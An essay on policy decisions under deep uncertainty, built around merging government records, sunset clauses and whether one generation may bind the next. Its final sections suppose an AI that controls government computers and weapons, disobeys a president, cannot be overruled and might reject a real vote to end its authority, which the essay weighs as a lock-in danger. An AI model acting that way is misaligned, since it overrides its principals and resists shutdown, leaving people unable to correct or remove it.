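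AI may be better than people at forecasting. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professional forecasters still beat the ten best AI systems, but the margin could easily be due to chance.

A legislature deciding whether to merge its records faces a harder question, because it must compare what would happen if it did with what would happen if it did not. About a year before Alexander wrote, AI was significantly worse at questions of this kind, and the experts he spoke to thought it still trailed the best humans. Even a correct answer could mislead, because governments that intend to abuse their power may be keener to merge records, and abuse would then tend to follow mergers even where the mergers did not cause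 it. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing whether AI can tell causation from correlation by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which, unlike in a real country, they can reload a saved position and change one decision.

### One decision, four rules

Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on the possible outcomes or their probabilities, as they can with the roll of a fair die. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* adds that they may also disagree about how the parts of a system affect one another or how much the outcomes matter.

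Merging all of a government's records into one system that AI can search could expose people who claim the same benefit twice, find families who qualify for help but never ask, and spare everyone from giving the same details to ten offices. It could also give a repressive future government a file on every critic. People disagree about how likely such a government is, how much the merged system would help it, and how much privacy is worth.

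The United States has already begun to merge federal records. In March 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate "information silos". *Data Silos, Dossiers, and Surveillance* (Venzke 2025), a paper for the American Civil Liberties Union, accepts that sharing data can bring benefits but warns of surveillance, misuse and security breaches. *The Dangers of Consolidating All Government Information* (Guariglia and Trujillo 2025) describes the aim as a single database that officials could search, perhaps by asking an AI.

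Invented numbers make it easier to compare ways of deciding. Suppose a system of merged records brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods if an accountable government runs it. If an abusive government takes over in the second period, it uses the system to cause a loss of 200. A second plan would link only a few records, such as tax and benefits, to answer fixed questions. It brings 6 per period, and an abusive government could use it to cause a loss of 20. The third choice is to wait until the second period's government is known and merge the records only if that government is accountable.

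| Choice | Total if the next government is accountable | Total if it is abusive |
|---|---|---|
| **Merge everything now** | 20 | −190 |
| **Link a few records now** | 12 | −14 |
| **Wait** | 10 | 0 |

The standard rule in economics is to maximise expected value, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If the chance of an abusive government is 2%, merging everything has the highest expected value, at 15.8. At 10%, linking a few records is best, at 9.4, and at 20%, waiting is best, at 8. The rule is sensible when people know the odds, but here a reasonable person might hold any of these probabilities, and each one favours a different choice.

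Defenders of expected value answer that nobody can avoid the question. Anyone who merges the records is acting as if the danger were small, and stating a figure at least lets other people challenge it. They should also state how long the system will last. Tetlock and colleagues note that people tend to underestimate how fast a small risk accumulates. With a risk of f per year, the chance that the event happens at least once in T years is

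1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% annual risk of an abusive government therefore becomes about 22% over 25 years, and government databases often last that long.

Maximin, the strictest form of precaution, selects the choice whose worst outcome is least bad, without using probabilities. In this example, it selects waiting. The rule is attractive when the worst outcome is terrible and nobody trusts the probability estimates. But it would give the same answer if the chance of an abusive government were one in a billion, and a state that followed it consistently could hardly keep tax records, since an abusive government could misuse those too. It also gives no clear guidance if inaction could be catastrophic, as Bostrom fears it could be in a vulnerable world. Precaution in international law is usually milder. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says only that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone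 cost-effective measures against serious environmental damage.

Robustness is a compromise between these rules. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes a method called Robust Decision Making. Analysts use computers to test a plan in a great many possible futures, rather than starting from a best estimate. They find the conditions in which the plan fails and revise it to fail less often or less badly. Linking a few records is not the best choice in either column of the table, but it does reasonably well in one and avoids disaster in the other. If an abusive government turned out to be twice as harmful, linking a few records would lose 34 and merging everything would lose 390.

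Someone still has to decide what counts as disaster and which futures to test. Officials who want a merged system might never test it against a government that ignores the courts, and no analyst can test a plan against something nobody has imagined. The method is more useful for finding a plan's weak points while there is still time to change it than for deciding whether to go ahead.

### What waiting is worth

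Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher applied the idea to wilderness. A country that leaves a valley alone this year can still dam it next year, but it cannot get the valley back after flooding it. So even someone who does not mind risk should require more than a small expected gain before building the dam.

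The same reasoning applies to merging the records. If the next government is accountable, merging now and waiting both bring the second 10. Merging now also brings the first 10 whatever happens, but it exposes the country to a loss of 200 with probability p. It is therefore better than waiting only if

10 > 200 × p

which means only if p is below 5%.

A minister who compared merging now with never merging would reach a different answer. Merging is worth 20 − 210p, which is positive when p is below about 9.5%. At 7%, it is worth 5.3, so the minister might approve it. But waiting would be worth 9.3, which is 4 more, because it keeps open the chance to find out more before deciding.

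The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. If an abusive government could cause a loss of only 50, merging now would be better as long as the probability of such a government was below 20%. If the loss could be 1,000, the probability would have to be below 1%.

Everything changes if the country can dismantle the system before an abusive government gets it. With a free and perfectly reliable way to do so, merging now would always be better, because the country would collect the first 10 and never risk the 200. If dismantling worked 80% of the time, the condition would become

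10 > 200 × p × 0.2

and merging would be better up to a probability of 25%. A promise that a later government can always switch the system off is therefore worth a great deal, if it is true.

A system that holds files on citizens is least likely to be dismantled under an abusive government, when removing it matters most, because such a government would want to use the files against them. The previous government would have to recognise this danger and destroy every copy before it left office. It might not get the chance, because an accountable government can become abusive without any handover.

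Before the Second World War, Dutch officials kept an unusually complete population register that included people's religion. When Germany invaded in 1940, the Dutch army surrendered within five days, and the occupiers used the register to help find Jews. They and their collaborators killed about three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands, a much larger share than in Belgium or France, though historians disagree about how much of the difference the register explains. In March 1943, resistance members set fire to the registry in Amsterdam but destroyed only a small part of it, and the Germans executed twelve men for the attack.

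Even in a democracy, courts can struggle to stop an established system. Since 1986, US agencies have used a program called SAVE to check the immigration status of people who apply for benefits. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) recounts how the government expanded it in 2025 by adding Social Security records and letting states check large numbers of voters at once. In June 2026, a federal judge set the changes aside. According to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information*, she found that the government had broken three laws and that some states had mistakenly removed citizens from their voter rolls using the system.

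The government asked the D.C. Circuit appeals court to suspend the ruling, and two of three judges refused in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Three weeks later the Supreme Court voted six to three to let the government keep using the expanded system for now, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database*. Whichever side finally wins, the new searches were available to states for more than a year before a court first ruled against them.

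Waiting also has a weakness, because an abusive government that inherits no merged system can build one. If there were a 75% chance that it would do so and cause the same loss, waiting would prevent only a quarter of the expected harm, and merging now would be better as long as the probability of an abusive government was below 20%. Advanced AI could make building a system later more likely, because it could match badly organised files that once took clerks years to sort. For waiting to remain useful, a government would also have to keep its records hard to merge, for instance by deleting old files and giving people a different identity number in each agency. These measures would make honest administration clumsier.

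### Planning for rulers nobody has met

A constitution has to work for rulers who have not been born yet. In a 1741 essay, David Hume endorsed the maxim that anyone designing a government should suppose every man to be "a knave", with no aim but private interest. He found it strange that this maxim could be true in politics when most people are not in fact knaves, and explained that people are more honest in private than as members of a party, whose approval protects them from shame.

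Hume's maxim makes p less important. A minister who promises never to misuse the system may be sincere, but the promise does not bind the minister's successors. Checks designed for knaves can also do harm. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey has argued that rules that treat everyone as a potential cheat can drive out the public spirit that makes people behave well unasked. A government should probably apply the maxim to anyone who can search everyone's records, but trust a caseworker who needs one file.

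In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that uncertainty can help people agree on good rules. Someone voting on this year's taxes knows whether they will pay more, but someone choosing a rule for setting taxes over the next 50 years doesn't know whether they or their children will be rich or poor, or in the majority or the minority. They therefore have a selfish reason to want a rule that is tolerable in every position. Buchanan and Tullock relied on uncertainty that people really have, unlike Rawls, who asked people to imagine that they did not know their place in society.

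They also proposed a way to choose how large a majority a decision should need. Requiring a larger majority limits the harm that other people can impose on you, but reaching a decision then takes more time and bargaining. The best majority minimizes the total of this harm and effort. It will be larger for decisions that can do grave harm. On this reasoning, a country might let a simple majority close a database but require two-thirds of parliament to add a new kind of search.

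The argument works only while people are uncertain about their own position. A party that expects to hold power for good, or a company that expects to run the government's AI, has little reason to accept limits that would bind only itself. If AI makes it clearer who will be powerful, agreement will get harder, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper argued that political philosophers should ask how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage, rather than who should rule. He favoured piecemeal reform over rebuilding society from a blueprint. Governments would make limited changes, check the results and correct mistakes. A government that followed this approach might link two sets of records in one city and publish the errors before going further.

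Small trials are good at finding wrong addresses and bad software, but much worse at showing whether a future ruler will be tempted to abuse a system, because that depends on the system's size and on who wins power. A series of small steps can also lead to a merged system that no parliament approved as a whole. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) describes the merging of US records as chaotic but falling roughly into three waves. It began with DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, moved on to agencies sharing data with immigration enforcement, and then reached the voter rolls. Popper's step-by-step method therefore needs someone to track where the steps are leading, and a limit that can't be crossed without a fresh decision.

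### Do sunset clauses work?

A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The aim is to make dismantling a power the default, so that its supporters have to win a vote to keep it.

US surveillance law offers some of the best evidence on how expiry dates in laws work in practice. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress passed the Patriot Act and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006, after two short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent. It kept renewing the other two. The National Security Agency was secretly using one of these to collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Members of Congress who voted to renew that power in 2011 could ask to read about the program in a classified setting, but the public did not know about it.

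Edward Snowden revealed the program in 2013. When the provisions next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress let them lapse for a day and then passed a law that ended the bulk collection. They expired again in March 2020, after the two houses failed to agree on terms, although the government could keep using them in investigations that had already begun.

Congress also renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The law lets agencies collect foreigners' messages without individual warrants, including many exchanged with Americans. In 2023, as the law neared expiry, the government released a court opinion that described improper FBI searches, including one for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. A proposal to require a warrant before searching for Americans' messages failed in the House in 2024 on a 212-212 tie. The 2024 renewal tightened the rules for FBI searches but widened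 the range of businesses that must help collect messages.

Britain's Prevention of Terrorism Act was meant to be temporary. Parliament passed it in November 1974, days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people, and set it to expire after six months. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law instead. France also extended some temporary emergency powers and then made them permanent.

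Sunset clauses seldom end a surveillance power by themselves. Near the deadline, legislators fear that voters will blame them for an attack if they let the power lapse, and the agency has most of the facts. But the clauses create a moment when critics can demand changes. That moment was useful in 2015 because people had learned what the government was doing, which they had not in 2006. A better clause would make agencies publish, well before the vote, how they had used the power. Texas does something similar with its state agencies. Most of them expire on a schedule unless the legislature renews them after a commission has reviewed their work. The legislature keeps most of them, but it has abolished dozens since 1977.

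For a merged database, the law would also have to cover what happens to the data. If the right to search expires but the files remain, a later government can restore the system with one vote. A sunset clause that required deletion would be much harder to reverse, so officials would resist it more.

### Early enough to change, late enough to know

The British scholar David Collingridge described the problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980): "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once people can see the need, the technology has become part of ordinary life, and change is slow and expensive. In his example, an early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time anyone worried about exhaust fumes and congestion, people had built cities around cars.

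Collingridge advised choosing technologies whose mistakes are quick to notice and easy to correct, rather than always acting early or always waiting. In the records example, this favours linking a few records over merging them all.

In a September 2025 interview with Wiblin, Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, argues for waiting to regulate AI. He thinks superintelligence is 80% to 90% likely within 20 years, but he says that nobody yet knows what form it will take or how its economics will work, and that early rules could lock a society into a bad path. For example, rules written to stop AI escaping control might burden open-source models, which anyone can copy and run. If the real danger turned out to be a few enormously powerful companies, those rules would have weakened one of the remedies.

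He adds that imposing a guess about the future on millions of people requires more confidence than acting on it privately. Established interests, such as professions protecting their jobs, may also capture a new regulator. And advanced AI could make better institutions possible, so giving new powers to existing ones may be a mistake.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that judges can deal with most new technologies by adapting general law on injury, contract and crime case by case, whereas statutes about particular technologies tend to favour established companies and then go out of date. US email law supports him. In 1986, when storage was expensive and few people kept old messages, Congress let the government obtain emails more than 180 days old without a warrant. By the 2010s people kept messages indefinitely. An appeals court ruled in 2010 that the government needed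 a warrant despite the statute, and in 2016 the House voted 419 to 0 to change the law, but the Senate never passed the bill.

These arguments are strongest against detailed rules for private companies and weaker when the government itself uses the technology. Congress can leave a chatbot company alone, watch what happens and act later, but if it does nothing about a merged database, officials will keep building it. Keeping the option to decide later would then require a law that stops them until more is known. Dickinson argues for restraint because officials cannot gather enough local knowledge to plan well, and the same reasoning should make people wary of an office that claims to know everyone from their files.

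The case for acting early is that if AI makes governments need their citizens less, people will have less to bargain with by the time the danger is obvious. Judges could still award damages to someone whom the police had wrongly watched, but that would be little use if the government no longer obeyed judges. And if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, a legislature that waits five years for better evidence may act too late.

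Early laws can still make things worse. A government might respond to fear of AI by allowing only two approved companies to build it, and then find those companies easy to control. The safest early measures leave later choices open, and Ball supports some of these himself. He thinks transparency requirements and whistleblower protections would help in almost any future. He opposed one California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported its successor in 2025, after new models had impressed him. Keeping records separate, deleting old ones and putting an expiry date on new powers also leave later choices open. If the fears prove exaggerated, a later parliament can undo these measures without much difficulty.

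### May one generation bind the next?

A lasting rule protects people from later rulers, but it also lets the dead govern people who never agreed to it. Thomas Jefferson made this objection in a letter to James Madison in September 1789. He wrote that the earth belongs "to the living", and calculated from French mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about 19 years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right".

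Madison answered in February 1790 that if a constitution kept expiring, people would fight over what came next, property would lose value as the date approached, and the government would never gain the respect that comes with age. He added that one generation does things for the next, such as repelling an invader or improving the land, and may fairly leave it part of the cost. Finally, he argued that people tacitly agree to a law if they could repeal it but don't.

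Jefferson had anticipated that last point. He wrote that the power to repeal is not equivalent to expiry, because factions, bribery and unequal representation can stop a majority from getting its way. The history of sunset clauses gives each of them some support. Expiry dates make legislators reconsider laws, as Jefferson hoped, but they also create crises in which people act out of fear. The political scientists Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions since 1789 have had a life expectancy of 19 years, which is about as long as Jefferson wanted them to last.

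Some constitutions contain rules that nobody may amend. Germany's, adopted in 1949, protects human dignity and the basic principles of democracy in this way, because its drafters remembered how Hitler had used legal powers to destroy the previous constitution. The American constitution protected the slave trade in the same way, by forbidding any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban it. In March 1861 Congress approved an amendment that would have permanently barred Congress from abolishing slavery in the states, but the Civil War made it irrelevant before enough states had ratified it.

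Supporters of entrenchment often compare it to Ulysses having his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The political theorist Jon Elster popularized the comparison but later came to doubt it, because the people who write a constitution are mostly binding others. The German rule is easier to defend than the American one because it protects later people's ability to govern themselves. On Christiano's account, an unamendable right to vote preserves everyone's equal say, whereas an unamendable policy on taxes or religion would give past generations more say than the living. Many rules fall between these cases, such as a ban on merging government records. It protects voters from intimidation, but a future society with better safeguards might reasonably want to lift it.

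Until now, constitutions have depended on judges, officials and soldiers in each generation to apply them, and those people have sometimes refused. The US Constitution required that people who escaped slavery by fleeing to another state be returned. But in the 1850s many northerners hid them, some juries refused to convict their rescuers, and several states passed laws to obstruct slave catchers. An AI system that enforced the Constitution exactly as its framers understood it would have sent the fugitives back.

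An AI that reliably enforced rules would be welcome if a president lost an election and refused to leave. If it controlled the government's computers and weapons, it could stop obeying that president, whatever the generals wanted. It could protect the right to choose a government better than human officials do. But it could also enforce a bad rule for centuries, which is the danger of lock-in.

It would also weaken Madison's case. People cannot tacitly agree to a law by leaving it in place if they have no way to remove it. Under a human constitution, they can usually find a way, if only by persuading enough officials to stop enforcing it. Under an AI that nobody could overrule, they would have only the procedures the original authors allowed, interpreted as those authors intended.

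A country could limit the AI to a few tasks that keep later choices open, such as ensuring that elections take place and that the losers leave office. It could also follow Jefferson and have the AI's authority expire after 19 years unless voters renewed it. But a would-be dictator could stage a false vote to switch off the AI, so the AI would need a way to recognise a genuine one. If its test were too lax, it would offer no protection, but if the test were too strict, the AI could reject a real majority's vote to end its authority.
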